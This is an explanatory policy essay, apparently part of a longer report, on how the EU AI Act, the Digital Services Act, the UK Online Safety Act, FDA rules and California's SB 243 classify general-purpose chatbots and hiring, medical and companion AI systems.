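The ranking tool profiles candidates, so it would be high-risk even if its vendor could describe ranking as preparation. The booking tool also handles personal data, including a candidate's need for an interpreter, but it makes no judgement about the person. For the same reason, sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

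A hiring tool can lose the exception by profiling people other than the applicants. The European Commission gives the example of software that checks whether recruiters are departing from company policy. If it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and loses the exception. A similar tool that audits completed hiring decisions using anonymised data keeps the exception. Neither result depends on whether any recruiter or applicant is worse off.

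A provider that claims the exception must write down its reasoning before it sells the system and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the full assessment, and they can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The July 2026 regulation kept registration but shortened the form. The provider must still name the condition it relies on but no longer has to summarize why it applies, so the public will find it harder to spot a doubtful claim.

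### Transparency duties and the new dates

The transparency duties in Article 50 depend on how a system interacts with people or what it produces. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. If the booking tool chats with candidates, it must be clear to them that they are talking to software, even though the tool is not high-risk.

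These duties can therefore apply to a system in any of the permitted tiers, and the "limited risk" level in the Commission's pyramid is really a set of extra obligations. An applicant may never interact with the ranking tool, but the high-risk rules still require the employer to tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them.

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that legislators postponed the high-risk rules but not the duties for chatbots and deepfakes. Providers of generative systems on sale before 2 August 2026 received four extra months, until 2 December, to start marking their output.

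The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The European Union moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities. The Commission also missed the 2 February 2026 deadline that Article 6 set for its guidelines, publishing only a draft in May. *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

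The postponement also lets more systems avoid the high-risk rules, which will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new date. A company that starts selling its ranking tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version without ever meeting the requirements, unless it intends the tool for public authorities, in which case it has until August 2030 to comply. A competitor that launches an identical tool a month later must comply immediately. Vendors update their software often, so many may soon lose this exemption, but an employer who wants the untested version has a reason to buy early.

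### Where harm comes in

Legislators weighed harm for whole groups of systems when they wrote the Act's lists. For recruitment tools, the Commission's draft cites discrimination as well as employers knowing far more than applicants about how hiring decisions are made.

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law. Under RGPD's *Article 7*, a copy of the provision, a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk at least as great as the uses already listed. The Act gives the Commission factors to consider, including how much harm such systems have already caused, how far a person can override them, and what benefits they bring. Officials therefore consider human control when deciding whether to list a kind of system, but it does not help a provider whose system is already listed.

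The Commission can add high-risk uses only within the Act's eight existing areas, which don't include companionship or emotional support. It could not add either one, even with overwhelming evidence that people are injured after conversations like that of the sixteen-year-old who tells a chatbot that she wants to die. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act. They would also have to do so to add or change a ban, as they did for nudification systems about two years after adopting the original text.

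The Commission must assess every year whether the high-risk list or the bans need amending, and report to Parliament and the Council, according to the European Commission's *Article 112* page. It published its first annual report in 2026. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also consider whether to extend the high-risk list's areas or add new ones. The July 2026 regulation seems to have delayed the power to add uses as well, since Article 7 is in the part of the Act whose start date moved. If so, the annual review will run for some time before the Commission can use Article 7 to act on its findings.

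Evidence about harm can also change the exception in Article 6(3). The Commission may add a condition if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and must delete one if the evidence shows that people need more protection. A vendor's ten years of fair rankings might therefore help make the case for exempting a whole class of tools.

Harm plays a larger part in enforcement. Fines for breaking most high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and regulators must consider the damage when they set the amount. Providers must report serious incidents. An authority can also demand changes to a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers people. For example, it could demand changes to the ranking tool if the tool passed all its tests and then placed every woman over fifty last.

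### Are the tiers really based on risk?

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, argues that much of the Act is risk-based only in name. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he supports matching duties to risk but finds that legislators gave too little weight to the benefits of AI, relied on little empirical evidence, and fixed the categories in advance. He thinks the Act regulates some systems too much and others too little as a result.

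Examples in the Commission's draft support him. A tool that assesses a person's creditworthiness is high-risk. But if a bank's AI assesses an owner who is backing a company's loan application, the draft leaves the tool outside the credit category, because the company is the main beneficiary. The owner may have as much to lose as any other borrower. By contrast, a small firm's tool for ranking six job applications counts as high-risk even if the manager reads all six.

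*Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2023), by Claudio Novelli and colleagues, makes the related criticism that the Act's categories depend on broad fields of application and so may misjudge the size of a risk. It proposes rating specific scenarios instead, with a method adapted from climate risk assessment. Under that method, a tool that cuts two thousand applicants to twenty with no human check would presumably rank well above the one that orders six.

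Sorting systems by the harm they cause would measure risk better, but before release the provider would usually have to estimate that harm, and it saves money if the estimate is low. It would also have to quantify unfairness, when researchers cannot agree on what a fair ranking is. An authority could check the estimate, but by the time it had enough evidence to prove the provider wrong, the tool might have rejected thousands of people who never learned why.

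The main argument for listing high-risk uses is that a vendor can find out before it sells anything that ranking applicants is high-risk, and a regulator can enforce the duties without waiting for a victim. The European Commission adds that an exhaustive list spares most systems in the eight areas of Annex III from unnecessary burdens. This defence is convincing for a tool with one obvious job, such as ranking applicants, but less so for borderline cases. The Commission's draft chapter on Annex III runs to nearly 150 pages, largely because companies need help finding where the categories begin and end.

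Ebers thinks that officials can repair much of the Act through guidelines and amendments to the lists. The draft takes the opposite course on the exception by ruling out any separate assessment of risk. This is a sensible precaution, since a provider could otherwise argue its way out of almost any listed use. But it means that only the Commission can correct a category that turns out to be too wide, and the quality of its decisions will depend on its evidence. Some of that evidence will come from providers claiming the exception, who now have to tell the public less about their reasons.

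## Where do general-purpose models fit in the AI Act?

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted systems by intended purpose and had no category for a model without one. A vendor can classify a CV-ranking tool as high-risk because its purpose is obvious. But a company that trained a large language model and sold access to it could truthfully have said that its customers decided what the model was for. The high-risk duties would then have fallen on whichever small firm built a recruitment tool on the model, which would have had no access to the training data and little chance of repairing a bias it found.

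### How the Act acquired a chapter on models

The Council settled its position in December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose, once the Commission had worked out how to adapt them. A provider could opt out by stating in its instructions that all high-risk uses were excluded, if it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse.

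Parliament voted on its own version of the Act in June 2023, which included duties for developers of what it called foundation models, regardless of how the models were used. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for models and proposed codes of conduct instead.

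In a December 2023 compromise, negotiators gave general-purpose models a separate chapter, with light duties for all of them and heavier duties for the most capable. They dropped the Council's plan for general-purpose systems, including its opt-out. The Act therefore has detailed rules for the model behind a chatbot but no special rule on whether the chatbot itself is high-risk.

### Generality, compute and systemic risk

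Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. Under one of the Act's recitals, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision, for example by having it fill in missing words. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines with another rough test, under which a model is general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 computing operations to train it and it can generate language, images or video.

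The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

The heavier duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

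Engineers estimate the number of operations used to train a standard language model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the Act's threshold of 10^25, while training it on 17 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold. The estimate does not depend on the model's intended use or on whether it has ever harmed anyone.

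A provider whose model crosses the threshold must tell the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of its test results or its number of business users.

Once a model is in this class, the Act focuses on the harm it could cause. The provider must test the model, including by simulated attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act defines these as risks that are specific to the most capable models and could spread widely and damage public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

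These rules apply to models based on their capability and define much of the provider's duty in terms of harm. A provider that breaches its duty can be sanctioned even if the harm never occurs. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply.

A voluntary *Code of Practice* fills in the detail. Its catalogue of systemic risks includes major accidents, loss of human control over AI, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). Companies that sign must allocate four internal roles for these risks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation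 in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026).

Schwab and colleagues point out that the most specific safety rules for models bind only the companies that signed the Code. Other developers still have duties under the Act, but much less guidance on how to meet them. Companies that followed a technical standard would be presumed to comply with the Act, a benefit the Code cannot offer. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested such a standard for these models as of October 2026.

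The Act's concept of systemic risk also fits poorly with the harms in ordinary conversations. Testing whether a model helps people with weapons would not reveal that it might rank women over fifty last in every recruiter's list. If thousands of employers relied on the model, the bias could conceivably be widespread enough to count as systemic, but to look for it, the developer would have to know how employers were using the model.

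### How other governments define these models

Most governments have not followed the EU in regulating models by capability. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya, as they stood on 30 July 2026. Seventeen define general-purpose AI or something close to it, such as generative AI. Fifteen of those define it by a written description, the kind of content a model produces, or both.

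Only the EU and South Korea add a capability threshold and a power to designate particular models. South Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, which is the figure some American laws use and ten times the EU's. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train is therefore presumed to pose a systemic risk in the EU but falls below South Korea's threshold.

Just over two-thirds of the 52 definitions that Schwab and colleagues collected do not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Eighteen describe generative AI only by its output. Such a definition covers a simple program that only writes product descriptions, and it leaves out the range of tasks that makes a chatbot hard to classify.

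The definitions also tend to appear in non-binding instruments. Only five of the twenty binding instruments in the survey define the class of AI at issue. No surveyed jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. The researchers acknowledge that the EU scores well partly because they based their framework in part on the AI Act. The survey also leaves out the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are.

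### Is the model the right thing to regulate?

Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI makes a poor regulatory target. Tools for hiring, lending and screening tenants all help someone make decisions about people, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency, and one set of rules can cover them. A general-purpose model can do those jobs, but it can also write children's stories, legal documents and code. These uses carry different risks, such as unsuitable content, invented facts and security holes in software.

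These uses have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size and training compute. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules based on those properties are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They note that compute can be a misleading sign of harm, since a bot that spreads misinformation may need very little of it and a harmless climate model may need a great deal.

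The AI Act keeps the climate model out of the systemic-risk class because it considers compute only for general-purpose models. But the class also leaves out the bot trained with little compute. Wang and colleagues note that some developers have matched the leading models with much less compute. The Commission could designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but someone would first have to notice how capable it was.

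One proposal would allow regulators to use technical measures such as compute only if a rule about uses is demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. Help with biological weapons seems to meet all three conditions. Making such weapons is already a crime, but a rule that takes effect after an attack is of little use, and the danger depends heavily on what the model can do. Unfair hiring does not meet the first condition, since legislators can write rules for hiring tools and have done so.

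Schwab and colleagues give another reason to regulate some capabilities at the level of the model. Whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and later safety adjustments, and every product built on it inherits that ability. A regulator that looked only at products would have to find the same fault many times. Wang and colleagues do not want to exempt developers either, because only a few companies build these models and those companies keep control of the core components.

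The two papers are closer than they first appear. Both allow for rules on models to address a few grave dangers, and for most other harms the use matters more. The AI Act regulates both models and uses, but its list of high-risk uses works only if someone can say which uses a general-purpose product has.

### Paragraph 12 and the general chatbot

Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, a regulator would read everything the provider publishes or signs about a system, including its instructions, contracts, usage policy, advertising and technical documents. If these promote the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" without consistently ruling out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

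Any limits on use should be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials, so a ban in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the presentation promotes the banned use.

Suppose a company's website promises that its chatbot can help "with any task at work" and shows no recruiters, while its terms forbid customers to use the chatbot to evaluate job applicants. If the company argued that it never promoted recruitment, it would probably lose, because hiring is a task at work and the limit appears only in the terms.

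The chatbot would then be high-risk for recruitment and for every other listed use the company had not excluded, such as marking exams or scoring borrowers. The exception for minor tasks would not cover ranking applicants, because that involves profiling them. The company would need to test and document the chatbot even though it has no single task to test.

The company could either rewrite its website or change the chatbot. In its chapter on elections, the European Commission accepts that a general-purpose system with sufficient safeguards is not intended to influence votes. It gives the examples of a chatbot that refuses to give voting advice and one that offers only neutral facts about parties and procedures. The company would presumably have a similar defence if its chatbot declined to rank applicants. Such refusals would be stronger evidence of its intentions than a sentence in its terms.

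### An office assistant, and a business that repurposes it

Another company might build an office assistant on the same model. The assistant's advertising, contract and manual all describe drafting, summarising and scheduling, and all prohibit customers from using it to assess applicants or staff. Under paragraph 12 the assistant is not high-risk, although it could rank forty CVs as well as the chatbot could. The two products are in different classes because their companies described them differently.

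An employer buys the assistant anyway and gives it standing instructions to score every applicant. This changes the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one, so under Article 25 the employer takes on the provider's obligations, including managing risks, testing the system and documenting it. The same happens if an employer puts its own name on a system that is already high-risk, or substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.

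The employer would struggle to do this for a model it cannot inspect. Article 25 normally requires the assistant's original provider to give the employer information and technical access, but not if that provider clearly ruled out high-risk use. An employer with thirty staff would do better to buy a tool built for recruitment, which may be what legislators wanted.

If the employer had used the general chatbot instead, the responsibilities would be reversed. The rule on changing a purpose covers only systems that are not already high-risk. If paragraph 12 had made the chatbot high-risk for recruitment, the employer would be only its deployer, and the chatbot company would keep the provider's duties. Paragraph 12 therefore determines who has most of the duties, as well as whether the product is classed as high-risk.

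The position of a recruiter who pastes CVs into the assistant just once is less clear. She has used it for something its maker ruled out, but may not have changed its purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Wang and colleagues expect disputes over responsibility to be long and expensive, because once a business has adapted a model, nobody can cleanly separate the business's contribution from the developer's.

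### Linked components and agents

Companies increasingly sell *agents*, AI systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal and may hand work to one another. An employer might link four of them. One collects applications, another extracts each person's qualifications, a third compares these with the job description, and a fourth writes to the five best candidates. The second agent might fall under the exception for narrow procedural tasks if it were judged alone.

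The European Commission would judge the agents together, as it would a ranking tool and a booking tool whose joint output influences a decision. Its draft extends that rule to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The extracting agent cannot be judged separately because the comparing agent depends on its work.

This deals well with a vendor that splits one ranking tool into several parts that each look harmless. It is harder to apply when the parts come from several companies. The draft refers to how somebody has "configured" the components, so the employer that linked them would presumably become the provider.

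But a manager might tell a general agent to fill a vacancy, and the agent might decide by itself to score the applicants, without anyone having configured a ranking tool. Arguably, the manager gave the agent a recruitment purpose by asking it to recruit. If the seller had advertised an agent that could run any project from start to finish, that purpose would come from the seller instead under paragraph 12.

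### Does paragraph 12 save the categories?

DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis, contains both main readings. Under the narrow reading, the Commission has largely confirmed that whoever directs a general tool to a high-risk use bears the burden. Under the broad reading, widely marketed general tools are presumed by paragraph 12 to have high-risk purposes unless their providers clearly exclude them.

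DLA Piper notes that providers often advertise general tools for human resources, legal research and public-sector decisions, so the broad reading would affect many products. *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, also takes the draft's examples as a sign that the Commission means to apply the high-risk rules broadly. If most general chatbots and assistants became high-risk, the category would be less useful to regulators deciding where to look first, because a program that people mainly use to write emails would have the same label as one that assesses asylum claims.

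The narrow reading has support elsewhere in the draft. A system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose does not include a listed use. On elections, the European Commission requires a system to be directed towards influencing votes, "not merely be incidentally capable of it". The Act also separates intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider could argue in court that the Commission treats failing to exclude a use as intending it. The Commission could fairly reply that a company offering its product for every use intends the listed uses too.

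Neither reading makes a chatbot high-risk just because it can rank applicants. A provider can avoid the duties by writing consistent limits on use, and many probably will. A company that wants the recruitment market could sell a separate hiring product that meets the requirements. Under paragraph 12, the categories would then still cover products that companies openly sell for listed uses, which is valuable. The paragraph would do much less about recruiters who use a general chatbot because they already have it open.

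By early December 2026, the Commission had not adopted the final guidelines, which it aimed to do by the end of the year. It had extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) notes that the Commission must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before adopting them. The law firm also writes that the Commission "may potentially" attribute high-risk uses to a general system, although the draft's wording is "will". The duties for listed uses are due to start on 2 December 2027, so a company that sells a general assistant has about a year to decide which uses to exclude, and does not yet know how firmly it must exclude them.

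## What happens when one chatbot spans several kinds of regulated service?

The maker of a general chatbot has to consider more than the AI Act's high-risk duties. Other laws cover search engines, social networks, medical devices and companion chatbots, and a single product can have features of several. Each category has its own test, which may depend on whether the chatbot searches the web, whether users can share what it produces, what its maker promises in advertising, or whether it can keep up a relationship with someone.

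### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission put ChatGPT in this class as a "very large online search engine". OpenAI has until January 2027 to start assessing and reducing systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, mental well-being, elections and public security, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI must also undergo independent audits and give outside researchers access to data.

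The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT could not search the web when OpenAI released it in November 2022, a few weeks after legislators adopted the DSA. OpenAI later added search, which brought ChatGPT into the category, though lawyers still had to decide whether a service that composes an answer instead of listing links is a search engine. In February 2026, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* urged the Commission to interpret the definition functionally and count such services as search engines.

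The Commission took ten months to decide. In October 2025, Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* reported that ChatGPT's search function had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold. A Commission spokesman said language models needed "case-by-case" analysis, according to The News International's *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*. Brandstätter (2026) noted in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* that the figure had risen to about 159 million by April and that the Commission was still assessing it.

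Before the decision, Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* cited a Commission source who said that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can send users to a website. The source said the conclusion "would have been different" if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as the chatbot Grok is. A chatbot's legal category can therefore depend on the product a company builds it into.

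The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web or reply from the model alone. The Commission relied on a count of 159.1 million users, which covers only search. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* has since reported 185.6 million search users for the six months to 30 September 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that search users are only part of ChatGPT's audience, and that the chat interface does not necessarily search anything.

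The status of ordinary chat is still open. If the sixteen-year-old who wants to die asks ChatGPT for the number of a crisis line and it looks one up, the designation covers that. If she describes how she feels and ChatGPT answers without searching, it is unclear whether the designation applies. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging.

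They offer two ways to bring chat under the rules. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and chat may be one of those. If it isn't, regulators can still examine how OpenAI designed the underlying model, since the model shapes the search answers too. The second route seems weaker for the girl's conversation, because an assessment of how ChatGPT chooses and cites sources would reveal little about how it treats a suicidal user who never triggers a search.

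The search-engine label may also matter under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Search Engine Journal reports that a July 2026 decision under the act lets chatbots with search functions obtain Google's search data if they meet the act's definition of a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI could one day face the act's duties for dominant "gatekeepers", though it would have to meet separate, stricter tests.

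The DSA's search engine category adapted well to chatbots that search the web. Legislators did not have to change its wording, because they had described what a search engine does for its users and left the form of the results open. The Commission and OpenAI had already been applying the DSA's general rules for search engines to ChatGPT since 2024.

### Two versions of Grok under British law

Britain's Online Safety Act began as a policy on harms. Sir Jeremy Wright was culture secretary when the government published its "online harms" white paper in 2019. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2026 that ministers had rejected a list of dos and don'ts because it would be "out of date almost as soon as you have finished writing it". They chose a *duty of care*, which requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of their own services (*Uncorrected oral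 evidence*, 2026).

That choice settled the duty, but Parliament defined the Act's scope with a list. The Act covers *user-to-user services* (where people share material with one another), *search services*, and services that publish pornography. It became law in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, but none of the three categories describes a person's private conversation with a chatbot.

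Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the regulator has no power under the Act over a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, the duties on illegal content apply only to material that users share with one another or encounter through search results.

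Even a chatbot that runs searches may fall outside some of these rules. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, observes that the Act defines search results as content presented "in response to a search request made by the user". When a chatbot runs a search without being asked to, the user has arguably made no such request. Rei-Anderson also doubts Ofcom's 2024 suggestion that the Act regulates whatever is written by "user chatbots", which are characters that one user creates for others to talk to. The Act covers content that other users may encounter, and nobody else sees a private conversation with a character.

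In January 2026 the gap became a national issue. People were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, through its account on the social network X to make sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. X is a user-to-user service, so it has to protect its users from illegal content whether a person or a chatbot made it.

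Grok was also available as a separate service, which people could use without posting anything. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there, only whether xAI had strong enough age checks to keep children away from pornography. A person could have made much the same abusive image with either version, but Ofcom could act on the image from only one of them.

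The difference between the two versions has some logic. A deepfake on a social network may reach millions of people, and Rei-Anderson argues that the Act is fundamentally a law about dissemination. Its risk assessments have to consider how "easily, quickly and widely" a service spreads content, but nothing spreads in the girl's conversation. Rei-Anderson therefore thinks "loophole" understates the problem, because adding chatbots to the Act's scope would subject them to duties that Parliament designed for something else.

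Other rules covered both versions of Grok. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened an investigation of both X and xAI on the day of Ofcom's announcement. It could investigate both because data protection law applies to any company that handles people's images, whatever service it runs. From 6 February it was also unlawful in Britain to create such an intimate image or ask for one, whichever tool a person used, but that rule applies to users and requires nothing of xAI.

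The Act's pornography category also covered a chatbot. Ofcom opened a separate investigation into the age checks of Novi, a companion chatbot service, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*. The category depends on what a service shows people, so it applies to chatbots as readily as to video sites. But it essentially only requires such a service to check ages.

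The UK government (2026) announced on 15 February that it would ask Parliament for the power to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Parliament granted that power in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April (MLex, *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties*, 2026). Ministers can now amend the Online Safety Act by regulations, without a new statute, to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* quotes the amendment as covering "any provision" of the Online Safety Act and reports a critic's objection to such wide powers.

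On 8 December the government began a seven-week consultation on how, not whether, to use the power. Reuters's *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom. The UK government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) justifies the proposal by noting that "two chatbots that pose a similar risk can have different protections". Providers in the new category would have to assess how likely their systems are to generate illegal material and take steps to reduce that likelihood. Ofcom could fine them up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

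The proposals would not cover harm that involves no illegal content. A chatbot that encouraged the girl to kill herself would probably break the new rules, but one that spent weeks persuading her not to confide in her parents might never write anything illegal. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) mentions other planned restrictions for under-18s, including a ban on sexual conversations with chatbots and compulsory breaks, which would cover some of that harm.

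The new category could also be too wide. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* says the power describes AI services as internet services capable, "in whole or in part", of producing AI-generated material. That could include an online word processor with a button for rewriting a paragraph, so the category's reach will depend heavily on the exemptions that ministers are consulting on.

Legislators can easily misjudge whom they are regulating. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, warns against assuming that the Act covers mainly large social networks. Before the Act passed, the government estimated that 80 per cent of the 25,000 British providers in scope had fewer than ten employees. Rei-Anderson raises a similar worry about AI, asking whether a site such as Hugging Face, where developers download models, could assess the risks of every model it hosts.

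### Medical advice and the maker's intention

The patient who asks about a spreading rash is using the chatbot much like a doctor. In both the United States and the EU, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. Regulators judge that intention largely from what the company publishes, much as they judge intended purpose under the AI Act. A magnifying glass sold to stamp collectors is not a medical device, even though a doctor could use it to examine a mole.

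In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Congress also excluded some decision-support software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices. AEI, a Washington think tank, describes the exempt tools as offering recommendations that nobody is obliged to follow. The tools must be for health professionals, who must be able to check the basis of the advice for themselves, so software that advises patients directly does not qualify.

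In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a clinician one specific diagnosis or instruction, or supported decisions too urgent for the clinician to check. The agency relaxed this in January 2026, saying it did not intend to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. In both versions, the FDA assumed the software was built for clinicians.

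Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested how general models handle these distinctions. They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 the FDA's criteria for software that is not a device, told them to stay within those limits, and asked for help with simulated clinical situations. The models complied in preventive care, but in emergencies every GPT-4 response and about half of Llama-3's gave the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates as a device. The FDA had not authorised any language model for this use.

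The study tested only two models, both now old, so it can't show how often current chatbots would do the same. But it does show that a model may perform a regulated function even when a company instructs it to stay out of that regulated category. The results did not make either model a medical device, because the companies were not selling them as one. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety, Ethics* reports that clinicians are increasingly using such models for decisions, and that the models would probably qualify as devices if companies marketed them for that use.

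One argument for keeping the test of intention is that regulating every chatbot that can give urgent medical advice would make companies either seek FDA authorisation for a product people mostly use for other things or block the advice. A bystander at a cardiac arrest might then get no help from a chatbot that could have explained chest compressions. Penn LDI says the study suggests such tools might have a role in helping people without clinical training.

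The patient with the rash bears the risk of this approach. He may get a confident diagnosis from a product that no regulator has checked for medical use, and the company's decision not to advertise medical advice doesn't make that advice any safer. If he had used an app sold for diagnosing skin conditions, its maker would have had to deal with the medical device rules first.

### California's definition of a companion

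California legislators wrote SB 243 after general chatbots had become common, and its definition differs accordingly. A *companion chatbot* is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The definition depends on what the system can do, so a company cannot avoid it by calling its product an assistant.

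The law, which has applied since January 2026, has three exclusions:

- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical assistance
- bots in video games that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that do not sustain a relationship or produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions.

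The first exclusion depends mostly on the word "only." A general chatbot that remembers earlier conversations and chats about anything is probably a companion under SB 243, even if most people use it to write emails. An office assistant is probably not, though that would be less certain if employees began to confide in it, since they would no longer be using it only for work.

A product can lose either of the other two exclusions if it changes. A smart speaker that plays music and sets timers is outside the law, but it could lose its exclusion if its maker added a model that remembered its owner's troubles. A game character loses its exclusion once it can talk about self-harm. Legislators based that limit on the harm they were worried about, although the law as a whole covers a type of product.

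SB 243 requires operators to have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is a machine. Anyone injured by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law therefore covers systems based on what they do, but some of its requirements address a particular harm, and private claims require an injury.

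SB 243 fits the sixteen-year-old better than the EU's search-engine category does, because coverage depends on what the chatbot can do, not on whether she has formed a relationship with it or triggered a search. Its main weakness is that the additional protections for minors apply only if the company knows her age. The law does nothing for the patient or the job applicant, whom legislators did not intend it to cover.

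New York's law on AI companions covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, and excludes those primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical help. This wording gives the maker of a general assistant a much better chance of staying outside the definition, though a lonely teenager might use the assistant in the same way in either state.

It is too early to know how well California's definition works in practice. Companies do not have to start sending the state their annual reports on crisis referrals until July 2027.

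### Stretching a category, adding one or following the harm

The EU extended an existing category to cover ChatGPT. The Commission needed no new law, and the duties will apply about fifteen months after OpenAI first reported enough users. However, the old wording limits how far a category can be extended, and a court can reject the extension, as the EU's Court of Justice did in 2019 when it kept Gmail out of a telecom category. This approach also tends to cover the part of a product that resembles the older service. For ChatGPT that part was search, which left open how to treat the private conversations that worry parents most.

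Britain chose to add a category. Parliament approved the power less than four months after the Grok images appeared, but the duties cannot begin until 2027, at least a year after the scandal. California moved at a similar pace, taking about eleven months from the introduction of SB 243 to its taking effect, though its legislators had the narrower job of writing one set of duties for one kind of danger. Britain's next change should be quicker because ministers can make it by regulations, but Parliament will examine it less closely than a new statute.

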